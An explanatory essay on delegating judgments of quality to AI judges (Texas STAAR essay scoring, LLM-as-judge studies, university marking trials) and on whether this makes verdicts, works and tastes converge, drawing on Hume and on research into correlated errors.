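# Delegating judgments of quality and taste to AI and the risk of converging standards

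## What does it mean to hand judgments of quality to AI, and what could converge?

Schools, funders, employers and online platforms increasingly use software to judge the quality of what people write and make. An AI judge is an AI system that scores, ranks, or accepts and rejects work. Some grade school essays, sort grant proposals and job applications, score stories and pictures, or decide which songs and videos a person sees first. One system can serve millions of people, and many institutions may buy the same one or build on the same underlying model. A judge's standard is the set of features that count for or against a work, together with the weight given to each. If thousands of separate judgments come to use one standard, or a few very similar ones, the verdicts may grow more alike, and perhaps the works and people's own preferences will too.

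### One essay, from text to consequence

In spring 2026, the Texas English I exam asked students to explain how the stage directions in a short play called *Winning* develop a character. In the play, Soledad, a keen basketball player, misses out on a place in a contest for new shoes, then offers to coach the hopeless boy who got in. One student wrote five paragraphs on how Soledad goes from devastated to annoyed to thoughtful, quoting a stage direction for each. The spelling is poor ("compeptition", "jelous") and whole paragraphs run on without a full stop.

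Texas scores these essays with a rubric, a set of written criteria and a scale that a human or machine judge has to apply. It allows up to 3 points for organizing and developing ideas and up to 2 for conventions such as grammar, punctuation and spelling. The Texas Education Agency's *English I Reading Language Arts Constructed-Response Scoring Guide* (2026) gives the Soledad essay 3 for ideas and 0 for conventions. Another essay in the guide, a single neat but thin paragraph, also totals 3, with 1 for ideas and 2 for conventions. A judge that counted conventions double would still give the Soledad essay 3 but would raise the neat paragraph to 5.

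The Texas Education Agency did not disclose whether a person or a program scored the Soledad essay, but a program normally scores English-language essays on this exam first. According to the agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023; STAAR is the state's testing program), people score a batch of trial answers, and the agency trains a scoring engine on those answers and scores. It then checks the engine on answers held back from training, where the engine must match human scorers as often as they match one another. During the exam, the engine turns each essay into measurements. These include grammar, spelling, text complexity, paragraphing, sentence variation and features associated with meaning, a state spokesperson said in The Gatesville Messenger's *Texas will use computers to grade written answers on STAAR exams*.

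The system gives each answer a score and a confidence value, which estimates how well the score matches what a human would give. Borderline and unusual answers go to human scorers, including answers whose vocabulary does not overlap with the training answers. An essay with many misspellings like "compeptition" might well be sent to a human for that reason. Human scorers receive at least a quarter of all answers, and any score they give stands.

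An exam result can affect a student's classes the next school year. The Dallas Morning News reported in *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) that seven students at one Dallas high school went from failing to passing their English exam after humans rescored their answers. Some of the students whose scores rose avoided remedial English, and one kept a place in an athletics period with the basketball team.

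### Three kinds of AI judge

The Texas engine belongs to the oldest family, models trained to reproduce past human scores. *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for England's exams regulator Ofqual, describes several ways to build one. The simplest combines hand-picked features, such as a measure of vocabulary, in a formula that an expert can inspect. Others use neural networks whose workings even experts cannot trace from essay to mark. Every version learns from examples marked by people, including any bias in those marks, so the engine's standard is roughly that of the people who scored the sample. In Texas, the sample is 3,000 essays, according to The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade*.

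A general-purpose language model, the kind behind chatbots, can score an essay using a rubric and perhaps a few marked examples. Most of the appeal is that it can do this without being trained on that particular exam. Human judgment enters through the wording of the rubric, and the model's general training settles whatever the wording leaves open, such as what makes a conclusion "effective". Williamson points out that such a model may also give the same essay different marks on different occasions. Standards can converge through what the rubrics leave open, because two universities can write quite different rubrics, send them to the same model, and share every judgment that neither rubric specifies.

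Recommender systems are software that predicts what each user will choose and orders what it shows accordingly. They have no rubric and instead infer quality, or a proxy for it, from what people click, finish, skip, replay or buy. Their standard is whatever helps predict the next choice. Because they can order items differently for each user, it is an open question whether they make people's cultural consumption more or less similar.

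### How much of the decision goes to the machine

An AI judge's influence depends on the role an institution gives it. It has the least influence as an adviser, when it proposes a score and a person decides. Williamson notes that this can go wrong unnoticed, because a reviewer who sees the machine's score first may anchor on it or approve it without scrutiny. Using the machine as a second marker avoids this because human and machine score separately, and work with a large gap between the scores goes to another reader. In triage, the machine does a first sorting that determines which submissions a human will read. It has the most influence when it makes the sole decision, which in England would break Ofqual's rules for regulated qualifications.

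Triage delegates more judgment to AI than it may seem to, because people choose only among the work the AI passes. Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals, an AI judge passes 20 to a panel, and the panel funds five. The AI alone has rejected 80 proposals. The panel can catch a weak proposal that the AI passed, but nobody will notice a strong one that it rejected.

Some employers already hand judgments of job applicants to automated systems. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, warns applicants in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) that an employer's system may reject a low-scoring application before a recruiter can review it. In *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO used evidence volunteered by more than 30 employers to conclude that many employers who automate recruitment are likely relying on solely automated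 decisions. The sample is small and self-selected, so it can't reliably show how common this is. The ICO also wants employers who do involve people to involve them for every candidate at a given stage.

Texas falls at two points on this scale. People also score about a quarter of the answers and can overrule the engine's first score. The engine alone scores the rest, unless the school district pays for a rescore.

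### Questions with answers, and questions of taste

Whether convergence is worrying depends partly on what is being judged. If a science exam asks which gas plants release in photosynthesis, the right answer is "oxygen", and markers who all accept it are all correct. Williamson reserves the word "accuracy" for cases like this. An essay may have a range of legitimate marks. An exam board can declare the senior examiner's mark to be the definitive one, but it is then measuring other markers' agreement with that examiner, not their accuracy.

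This distinction has already come up in court. When Texas school districts challenged the scoring engine, they pointed to scores that rose after humans rescored the answers. The Texas Fifteenth Court of Appeals replied in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025) that a rescore can show whether the engine and a human agreed, but not necessarily which of them was "right". That seems correct, but it also applies to the engine's own test, which it passed by agreeing with human scorers.

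Most real judgments mix things that can be checked with things that are harder to check. Spelling, for example, is much easier to check than the force of an argument. Whether the project in a grant proposal will work can be checked too, but only years later, and usually only if the project is funded.

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the classic essay on the subject, the Scottish philosopher David Hume considers the idea that every feeling about a poem is equally right because a feeling refers to nothing outside itself. He thinks nobody really believes this, since anyone who rated the minor poet Ogilby level with Milton would be ignored. He also sees that agreement on general terms hides disagreement about cases. Every critic praises elegance and simplicity, but critics disagree when they turn to particular works. Rubrics have the same weakness, since graders can all agree that writing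 should be "effective" and still disagree about whether a given piece is.

For Hume, the standard of taste is the "joint verdict" of good critics, who have strong sense and a delicate perception, have practised and compared widely, and are free of prejudice. A later article, *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste*, finds two standards in his essay, the general rules of art and this joint verdict. They look a lot like a rubric and a panel of judges.

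A story that Hume tells from *Don Quixote* suggests why the verdict should be joint. Two men taste wine from the same barrel. One calls it good apart from a hint of leather, the other good apart from a hint of iron, and the company laughs at both. When they empty the barrel, they find an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. If both men had shared the first man's palate, they would have noticed only the leather. This is an argument for having several judges who differ, and it holds even if there is a fact of the matter about what they are judging.

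Hume himself tells the story to make a different point, that some palates are finer than others. He also held that the principles of taste are nearly the same in everyone, so defenders of shared standards can cite him too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* cautions that his old-fashioned terms invite conflicting readings. He is clearer that no standard can settle some differences in taste. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume thinks such preferences blameless, but a single judge with one set of weights has to rank the three authors anyway.

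### Standards were already shared

People were standardising judgments of quality before AI. Examiners for England's national exams go through standardisation, training that aligns their marks with the mark scheme and the principal examiner. Human scorers in Texas must pass a qualifying set before they may score anyone. Hume says that many people perceive beauty only faintly until a critic points it out, and that each person won over wins over another. Hullman, Holtzman and Gelman (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment*, argue that people interpret a painting in a museum by a learned procedure, which art history and art criticism developed over time. A literary prize puts one small panel's choice on display in bookshops, and until 1955 British television had a single broadcaster. So the baseline for any claim about AI is a world that already has a good deal of uniformity,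 some of it deliberate and useful.

Having so few separate judges apply one standard may be new. The Austin Chronicle reported that Texas hired about 15,000 human scorers before the change and almost 10,000 fewer the year after. People trained on the same rubric still misapply it in slightly different ways, whereas a single scoring engine repeats its mistakes on every similar essay.

### Verdicts, works and tastes

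Verdicts, works and tastes could each converge. Verdicts converge when different judges increasingly give the same work the same score. Works converge when the essays, proposals or artworks of different people become more similar. Tastes converge when people's own preferences and judgments become more similar.

For verdicts, researchers often start with the correlation between two judges. Take five essays, with scores out of 10 from judges X and Y.

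| Essay | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 6 |
| D | 6 | 5 |
| E | 8 | 7 |

Both judges average 5. The correlation is calculated from each score's distance from that average (X: −3, −1, 0, 1, 3; Y: −1, −2, 1, 0, 2). Multiplying the two distances for each essay and adding the products gives 11. Dividing 11 by the square root of the two judges' sums of squared distances multiplied together, √(20 × 10) or about 14.1, gives a correlation of 0.78. A correlation of 1 means that the scores rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means no linear relation. Yet X and Y never give an essay the same score. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures rank correlation (whether two judges put items in the same order) separately from exact agreement.

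If the pass mark is 6, X passes D and E, while Y passes C and E, so the author of C fails with one judge and passes with the other. If a copy of X replaces Y, C fails with both. Whether that is a loss depends on whether C deserved to pass. The theory of monoculture, in which one judge is behind every decision, deals with this question.

Two good judges ought to track the same quality, so a high correlation between them is not a defect in itself. The problem is correlated errors, which are mistakes that different judges tend to make on the same items. If a careful panel would have given essay B a 7, then X and Y both misjudged it badly, and consulting the second judge did not reveal the mistake. DeShong and colleagues note that language models can agree with one another and still be inaccurate if they share a bias. Finding such errors requires a reference outside the judges, and for questions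 of taste it may be hard to say what that would be. A correlation of 0.78 this year is evidence of convergence only if the judges, or the people they replaced, used to agree less.

Evidence of one kind of convergence is not evidence of the others. A thousand schools could adopt the same scoring engine without changing how their students write, if the students had never heard of it. Students could all draft with the same chatbot while their teachers disagreed as much as ever about the quality of the work. Two neighbours could hear the same ten songs every day and like different ones.

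One kind of convergence could plausibly lead to another through a feedback loop, in which a judge's verdicts change the works or tastes that shape later verdicts. Sarah Walker, an English teacher in Austin, told The Austin Chronicle that she thinks she once had AI score a practice essay, since AI would be scoring her students' essays on the exam. A classroom habit like that might pull essays toward whatever the AI scores highly. But this is one teacher and probably one exercise, and to show that the essays did change, someone would have to compare essays from before and after.

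## Do AI judges agree with people, or mainly with each other?

A school or funder that replaces human markers with an AI judge also replaces their standard with the AI's, so it matters how much the two differ. Researchers often check AI judges by measuring whether they agree with one another. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a test of AI models on magistrate-level legal tasks, four AI judges ranked the models almost identically, with a concordance of 0.984 (1 means identical rankings). The paper presents this as a sign that the judges were responding to real differences in quality. That may well be true, but a shared bias would also have produced matching rankings.

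People are the obvious outside check on AI judges, but people disagree too, so the comparison needs three figures: how well AI judges agree with one another, how well people agree with one another, and how well AI judges agree with people. Suppose AI judges correlate with one another at 0.7 and with human markers at 0.5. If the human markers also correlate with one another at only 0.5, an AI judge agrees with a person as well as another person would, and there is little cause for concern. If the human markers correlate with one another at 0.7, each group has its own standard, and the agreement among the AI judges mainly shows that they share theirs.

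### Five judges and three people

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) collected these figures in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* for answers that language models wrote in Indian languages. Their 42 AI judges were 15 ordinary language models and 27 versions of three open models that they had trained or prompted further. One set of answers covered health questions in three languages, and the other covered health, money and daily life in eight (Bengali, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Odia, Tamil and Telugu).

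In the eight-language set, three people separately scored each of 1,182 answers, so agreement between people can be measured. Only five of the 42 judges scored these answers, which limits the three-way comparison to DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B. The people and the judges used three rubrics: linguistic acceptability (whether an answer sounds grammatical and natural to a native speaker), hallucinations (whether it contains unsupported content) and task quality (whether it meets requirements that someone can verify). The figures are average correlations between pairs of individual raters.

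| Rubric | AI with AI | Human with human | AI with human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On linguistic acceptability, the AI judges agree with one another exactly as much as the people do. If they were in effect five more people, their agreement with the human judges (last column) would also be about 0.36, but it is 0.207, or 58% of the human level. On task quality, the only rubric that Mukherjee and colleagues count as objective, the AI judges reach 88% of the human level. Counting hallucinations as subjective is a little odd, since one can often check whether a claim has support. However, the researchers instructed the judges not to browse, so the judges had to rely on what they already knew.

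Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of scores that a straight-line prediction from the other set can explain. A correlation of 0.207 therefore means that an AI judge's scores explain only about 4% of the variation in a person's scores for how natural an answer sounds. Another person's scores explain about 13%. Both shares are small because individual people disagree a lot about what sounds natural. For task quality, the shares are 17% for an AI judge and 22% for another person.

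These three correlations allow a rough correction for this individual noise. Dividing the AI-with-human correlation by the square root of the product of the AI-with-AI and human-with-human correlations estimates how closely the AI judges' shared view tracks the people's shared view. The result is 0.207 / √(0.356 × 0.357) = 0.58 for linguistic acceptability, 0.67 for hallucinations and 0.83 for task quality. The estimate assumes that the remaining quirks of individual raters are unrelated to one another. If that is roughly right, the two groups have overlapping but clearly different standards for good language, and fairly similar ones for whether an answer did its job.

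Averaging three people's scores cancels part of their individual noise, so a judge looks better against the average than against any one person. On task quality, using the average raises the AI judges' correlation from 0.418 to 0.519, which seems to put them ahead of the people at 0.474. To make the comparison fair, Mukherjee and colleagues also held out each person in turn and scored both that person and each AI judge against the average of the other two. They report the results as angles, which I converted back to correlations. On linguistic acceptability, the AI judges reach about 0.25 and the held-out person 0.43. On task quality, the AI judges reach 0.49 and the held-out person 0.55, so the apparent AI lead disappears.

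The gap between AI-with-AI and AI-with-human agreement also varies a lot by language, from 0.005 in Telugu to 0.227 in Bengali. It looks much wider on the health questions in three languages. When judges had to pick the better of two answers to these questions, AI judges' agreement was 0.445 with one another and 0.128 with people on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of that gap could come from people disagreeing among themselves, but the human ratings were merged into a single pool, so there is no human-with-human figure.

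A few of the questions suggest what the AI judges might be missing. One parent asked which department should stitch a nine-year-old's cut forehead to avoid a large scar. The AI response favoured a plastic surgeon, while the response closer to human priorities noted that emergency doctors and general surgeons handle many such cuts well, and considered cost and access. Another person wanted to complain about a local health centre that demanded money. The AI emphasis was on the complaints procedure, while the human emphasis was on the fear of retaliation from a clinic the patient still depended on. But when someone asked which documents they needed to open a bank account, all five AI judges and all three people gave full marks for task quality. Mukherjee and colleagues picked these examples by hand and offer them only as illustrations.

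### More judges and more training

The usual remedy for an unreliable judge is to average several, which cancels the quirks of individual judges but not those they all share. In the matched comparison on linguistic acceptability, using five AI judges instead of one raises the correlation with the human average from about 0.25 to 0.38. Each extra judge adds less than the one before, and Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar judges would reach only about 0.40, slightly below the 0.43 for a single held-out person. On hallucinations, the estimated limit for AI judges is 0.43, against 0.44 for one person, and on task quality, two judges already do better than one person.

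Averaging helped, and a panel of five AI judges comes close to one extra human reader even on the subjective rubrics. But institutions can also add people to a panel. If people's individual quirks are independent, five people would reach about 0.62 on linguistic acceptability, and a very large human panel about 0.73. Adding people keeps improving the average because it converges on what the human raters share, which differs from what the AI judges' average converges on.

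Mukherjee and colleagues also tried to close the gap by training three open models (Sarvam-M, Gemma 3 and Aya Expanse), using the health questions and 5,683 human ratings. They gave some versions preference training as well, which adjusts a model toward the answers that raters prefer, using 2,935 pairs in which a person had picked a winner. Before training, the models' scores had only about a third of the spread of the human scores. Afterwards, their spread slightly exceeded the human one. But the average correlation with the human ratings rose only from 0.08 to 0.13, and at most 3.5% of the change in scores was in the direction of the human ratings.

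A judge can therefore give scores with a realistic spread and still rank the answers by its own standard. Showing the judge a few human-scored examples while it was judging worked somewhat better. With this method, one version of Sarvam-M reached 0.184, ahead of the much more capable GPT-5.5 at 0.123. It is hard to tell how good 0.184 is because nobody knows how closely the people in this set agreed with each other.

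### The same wrong answers

Multiple-choice questions have an answer key, so shared mistakes can be identified directly. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analyzed models' answers from two public leaderboards, Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions) and one from HuggingFace (349 models, 12,032 questions). To exclude agreement on right answers, they looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

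When two models both answered a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Each question has three wrong options, so random picks among them would match a third of the time. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. In the paper's regression, this rises to about 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, while being from the same company adds only 2 percentage points. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, a shared company adds about 7 points and a shared base architecture about 8, compared with 5 for the same increase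 in accuracy. Institutions will generally want the most accurate judge, so if these results carry over to judging, they could end up with similar mistakes even if they buy from different companies.

But a high rate of matching errors does not by itself show a blind spot peculiar to AI. Exam writers deliberately include tempting wrong options, and well-prepared students probably fall for the same ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to correct than others, and that more accurate models may prefer those. They did not compare the models with people.

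They did show how correlated errors distort scores when one model judges another. They took the most accurate model from each company and used its answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It also marked right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself, so it underrated stronger models. Some judges especially overrated models from their own company.

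Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, compares AI judges with people on a different task. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. Across 1,000 pairs, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. By a standard formula from survey sampling, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)). Adding more judges with the same average correlation would never raise this above about 2.6.

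Kohli repeated the test on two similar datasets and got 2.4 and 2.5 effective votes. Ten human labels gave between 4.0 and 5.8, so people also make correlated errors, but less so. All nine AI judges gave the same answer to 319 of the first 1,000 pairs, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Choosing judges from different companies did not help, as the three most correlated pairs of judges all crossed companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the most correlated. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable minority readings of an ambiguous sentence. But even on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges gave only 2.7 effective votes.

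A unanimous panel of AI judges is much weaker evidence than it looks if the judges tend to make the same mistakes. *JuryProbe* (2026) addresses this problem in fact-checking, where several judges may all miss the same false claim. Its method checks the riskier approvals against evidence instead of relying on the panel's agreement.

### Where a shared standard could come from

Mukherjee and colleagues suggest two reasons why models from rival companies might judge alike, though they tested neither. The first is that the models are trained on much of the same text, so they may pick up the same idea of what a good answer looks like. The second is that their preference training is similar. Developers ask people, or another model, which of two answers is better and adjust the model toward the preferred answers. If several companies reward thorough, well-organised answers, their models may come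 to score other people's work highly for the same qualities.

The evidence for these explanations is indirect. In both Kohli's panel and the one that judged health answers for Mukherjee and colleagues, the most similar pairs of judges came from different companies, which suggests a cause common to the industry. The training experiment suggests that the standard forms early, since thousands of human ratings barely changed it, but perhaps a few thousand were too few. More accurate models may also be learning the same things, including the same half-truths. A cleaner test would be to train otherwise identical models on preferences from groups of people who want different things and see whether their verdicts diverge.

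A third possible cause is that AI judges favour text like their own. DeShong and colleagues cite earlier research in which judges recognised and preferred their own writing, and later work that linked this preference to how familiar the text was to the judge. This could matter a lot for convergence, because if models write alike, a judge that prefers familiar text will also tend to favour text from other companies' models.

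Two direct tests found no favouritism by AI judges toward their own model families. DeShong and colleagues had five judges score a dental hygiene coach, and none met their criterion for favouritism. Mukherjee and colleagues found that judges rated answers from their own family about the same as other judges did, with gaps of at most 0.035 standard deviations. But this second test compares judges only with each other, so it cannot detect a liking for AI-sounding text that they all share. Every answer in it also came from a language model, so it could not show whether judges prefer AI writing to human writing. Such a shared preference would be the most important form of self-preference, and the question remains open, at least for this kind of judging.

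### Studies that find human-level judges

Several studies report AI judges that agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models, including GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and many open models, on 1,994 answers that three experts had also scored. Half of the models agreed with the experts at least about as well as the experts agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.80). But the judges were given a correct answer and only had to decide whether another answer matched it.

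In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the AI judge decided whether a response broke a specified rule. Its kappa with six annotators was 0.71, within 0.05 of their agreement with each other. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), AI judges scored proposed scientific laws on three dimensions. Their agreement with the combined labels of five experts was 0.77 to 0.84, within the range for pairs of experts. These tasks look closer to checking than to taste, which fits with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding of near-human agreement on a checkable rubric.

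However, measured agreement can depend on which human labels the AI judges are compared with. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports that AI judges agreed with the majority vote of human annotators more than pairs of annotators agreed with each other. The paper cautions that this comparison is uneven because a majority vote removes some of the individual noise. The comparison with the five experts' combined labels has the same weakness.

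He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, measured how much this matters, using Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. They revisited three earlier tests of AI judges on software: summaries of code, the messages programmers write to explain a change, and the readability of code. On readability, the model Mistral Large agreed with the combined score of nine people at 0.28, while the nine agreed with each other at 0.23. But a held-out person agreed with the combined score of the other eight at 0.40, so the AI's apparent lead disappeared when people were also compared with a combined score. The gap between 0.28 and 0.40 was not statistically significant, with only 124 pieces of code.

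AI judges can also seem to beat people on the items people dispute most, as GPT-4 Turbo did on code summaries. But when He and colleagues put a person in the judge's place and used the other two raters' disagreement to pick the disputed summaries, that person had a bigger lead than GPT-4 Turbo had on the same summaries. Picking items because two people disagreed on them makes both people look unreliable, so almost any third judge seems better.

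He and colleagues also ran three more recent models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, on all three tests. Over the full sets of items, each model scored significantly below the held-out person on every criterion. For whether a summary of Java code covered what the code did, the person scored 0.84 and the models between 0.49 and 0.59. For readability, the person scored 0.40 and the models 0.17 to 0.19. The newer models also did not consistently outperform the older judges. CodeVisionary, a panel of AI agents that discuss a score before settling on it, was close to people on conciseness and readability but far behind on fluency. These results are good evidence that more capable models had not closed the gap with people on these tasks. But the researchers did not report how closely the three newer models agreed with one another, so it is unclear whether they missed the human standard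 in the same way.

The best evidence against the view that AI judges mainly agree with each other comes from *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026). Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, rated about 500 sentences for how positive they were and about 500 for how toxic, using several scales and prompts of varying detail. Averaged over each set of sentences, their scores differed from the human average by only 0.11 points on a seven-point scale. An average of 10 people for sentiment and 15 for toxicity is easier to match than one person's ratings, but this probably does not explain the result. Agreement among the people on toxicity was 0.68, which implies that one person's agreement with the average of the other 14 would be roughly 0.81. The AI judges' agreement with the human average was 0.91 to 0.94. Averaging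 three AI judges also cut the remaining deviation by more than a third, as one would expect if their errors differ.

Judging toxicity is subjective, so whether a task is checkable or subjective cannot fully explain how well AI judges agree with people. An AI model wrote the sentences, with instructions to vary how toxic they were, which may have made the differences clearer than in real comments. Perhaps people also share a standard for rudeness that appears throughout the text models learn from, while what a worried parent in Kerala needs from a medical answer appears much less often.

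Even here, the AI judges agreed with one another far more than the people did (0.96 versus 0.68 on toxicity). If a platform replaced a varied group of human raters with these models, the average score for a comment would hardly change, but most of the disagreement would disappear. For example, a joke that offends a third of people and amuses the rest could get a similar middling score from every AI judge.

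## What happens when AI grades essays?

Software has scored essays for more than two decades, and in that time researchers and students have learned what earns a high score. A program's scores can match those of human markers even when they are based on quite different features of the text.

### From counting words to reading

Older scoring engines, which predict human scores from measured features of an essay, tend to give length a large weight. Strong writers usually write more in a timed exam, so word count predicts human scores fairly well. A student who knows this can pad an essay to try to raise its score without improving the writing.

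The Educational Testing Service, which runs the GRE (a US graduate admissions test), has an essay-scoring engine called e-rater. In *Stumping e-rater* (2002), Powers, Burstein and colleagues asked writing specialists to write essays that would fool it. The specialists found it easier to get undeservedly high scores than undeservedly low ones, and an essay that repeated the same paragraphs dozens of times scored very well.

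The best-known demonstration that essay-grading software can be fooled came in 2014, when Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a group of students built the BABEL generator. The program takes a few keywords and produces grammatical but meaningless sentences full of rare words. Commercial grading engines scored its essays near the top of their scales. Researchers at the Educational Testing Service later developed a filter to detect such essays.

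Language models, which need no training on past scores, were no better at first. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) describe a 2023 test in which GPT scored essays by learners of English. Its agreement with human scores was only 0.39 on weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large gaps more than small ones. Agreement rose to 0.62 when researchers added the old hand-built measurements of the text.

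A current model would probably notice that a BABEL essay is meaningless. The 2026 marking studies used sensible answers, so they didn't test this, but some of them measure how closely AI marks still follow surface features of the writing.

### Where AI marks count

In Texas, an older kind of scoring engine determines the scores of most written answers on the state exams. In China, AI tools that score essays and correct them sentence by sentence are spreading quickly through primary and secondary schools, according to *人民直击｜AI批改作文，什么评分标准？* ("AI grades essays, by what standard?", 2026), an article on the state news site People's Daily Online. Makers of education apps and study devices advertise the tools as being as good as famous teachers.

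Universities have mostly let individual staff decide whether to use AI in grading. Imperial College London appears to have no firm guidance on how far lecturers may use AI in assessment, and staff in some departments use it to help with marking, according to the student newspaper article *How do Imperial educators use AI for assessment?* (Daka, 2026). Companies that sell course software now advertise built-in grading tools. Many students also ask chatbots to judge their drafts before submitting them, so AI standards can influence an essay even where people do all the official marking.

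There is little evidence on how AI marking and feedback affect learning. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, covered a randomised trial with 193 teachers in Turkey, but the teachers mainly used the AI tool to produce lecture notes, assignments and exams, so the trial provides almost no evidence about grading.

### Generous, harsh or just cautious?

In August 2026, Times Higher Education ran the headline "AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans". Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) reported the experiment behind it in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*. They used 50 first-year bioscience essays of about 1,500 words, each already marked by one academic on seven criteria. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant marked the essays in four ways: with only the rubric, with the rubric and all the essays in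 one running chat, with example human marks, and with example marks plus feedback.

The academics' average mark was 66.1 out of 100. The AI average was higher in seven of the eight combinations of model and method, by up to 7.3 marks, although one of those seven differences was not statistically significant. In the eighth, GPT-5.1 Instant with only the rubric averaged 3.6 marks lower than the academics.

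The three models that Corsi and colleagues tested were slightly harsher than human markers at every university, so the headline is accurate for this experiment, but it doesn't generalise. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of 4,315 essays in which people were also generally more lenient than language models. In the paper's own test on handwritten exams, however, the AI was slightly more generous.

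The finding that AI graders bunch marks together is more robust than the finding that they mark generously. Kay and colleagues estimate that an essay given 50 by a person would get about 66 from the AI, and one given 80 would get about 67. Such a marker would hardly distinguish a bare pass from outstanding work, even though its average is only a few marks from the human average.

Corsi and colleagues ran the largest of the university tests, on 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham. The work came from 125 student volunteers, according to the University of Cambridge, and staff had marked it for the students' degrees. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each marked every assignment. The researchers used a fifth of the assignments to choose the best prompt for each model and tested the models on the rest. The table shows the average gap between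 AI and human marks, grouped by the human mark.

| Human mark | AI mark minus human mark |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above | −11.9 |

At British universities, a mark of 70 or above earns a First, the top degree class. An essay that a lecturer marked at 75 would on average get a mark in the low 60s from an AI, a full class lower.

Some of this gap would appear with any second marker. Some essays that got 75 had a generous marker, so another lecturer would on average mark them down too. Corsi and colleagues cite studies of British university marking in which two human markers' scores correlated at between 0.47 and 0.93. If both markers use an equally wide range of marks, the correlation is also the share of a gap between essays that remains, on average, after re-marking. A ten-mark gap would therefore shrink to between 4.7 and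 9.3 marks with a second person, compared with between 2.5 and 3 with the AI models. On these figures, AI marks do bunch together, but comparing them with a perfect match exaggerates how much. The correlations come from other students and exams, and Corsi and colleagues had only one official mark per assignment, so they can't fully separate AI error from human noise.

One plausible reason AI marks bunch together is that a marker who is unsure how good an essay is can reduce the expected error by guessing near the average. The researchers may have encouraged this slightly by choosing each model's prompt by its squared error, which penalizes large errors heavily. Explicitly telling the models to avoid bunching made none of them more accurate. Stretching the AI marks afterwards to match the spread of human marks didn't work well either, because it also enlarged the errors.

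Kay and colleagues suspect that the rubrics contribute to the models' grading problems. The top bands often differ by a single word, such as "excellent" or "outstanding", and experienced markers have learned what their department means by each. Corsi and colleagues found a surprising result that fits this explanation: giving the models a university's full rubric improved none of them and made Gemini's marks noticeably worse. A department's standard depends partly on its markers' habits, so a model given only the rubric may fall back on its own idea of an average essay.

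Bunching also affects how accurate AI marking looks in a university trial. At Cambridge, where more than half the marks were in the 60s, the AI models gave the same degree class as the human marker 63% of the time, according to OPRAISE's report *AI in University Assessment*. At Manchester Metropolitan, where marks were much more spread out, the figure was 35%. But the mix of grades explains only about an eighth of the difference in average error between the two. Even for work in the 60s, the models were more than twice as far off at Manchester Metropolitan, and nobody knows whether this was because of the assignments, the students' writing or the human marking. Good results at one university are therefore weak evidence that AI marking will work well at another.

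### What the marks follow

Corsi and colleagues also measured 33 features of each assignment, including vocabulary, sentence structure, errors and word count. These features, together with the university, explained 11% of the variation in human marks and 32 to 37% of the variation in each model's marks. Random variation in marking accounts for part of the difference, since no feature can predict it. But even if half the variation in human marks were random, the features would explain only about 22% of the rest.

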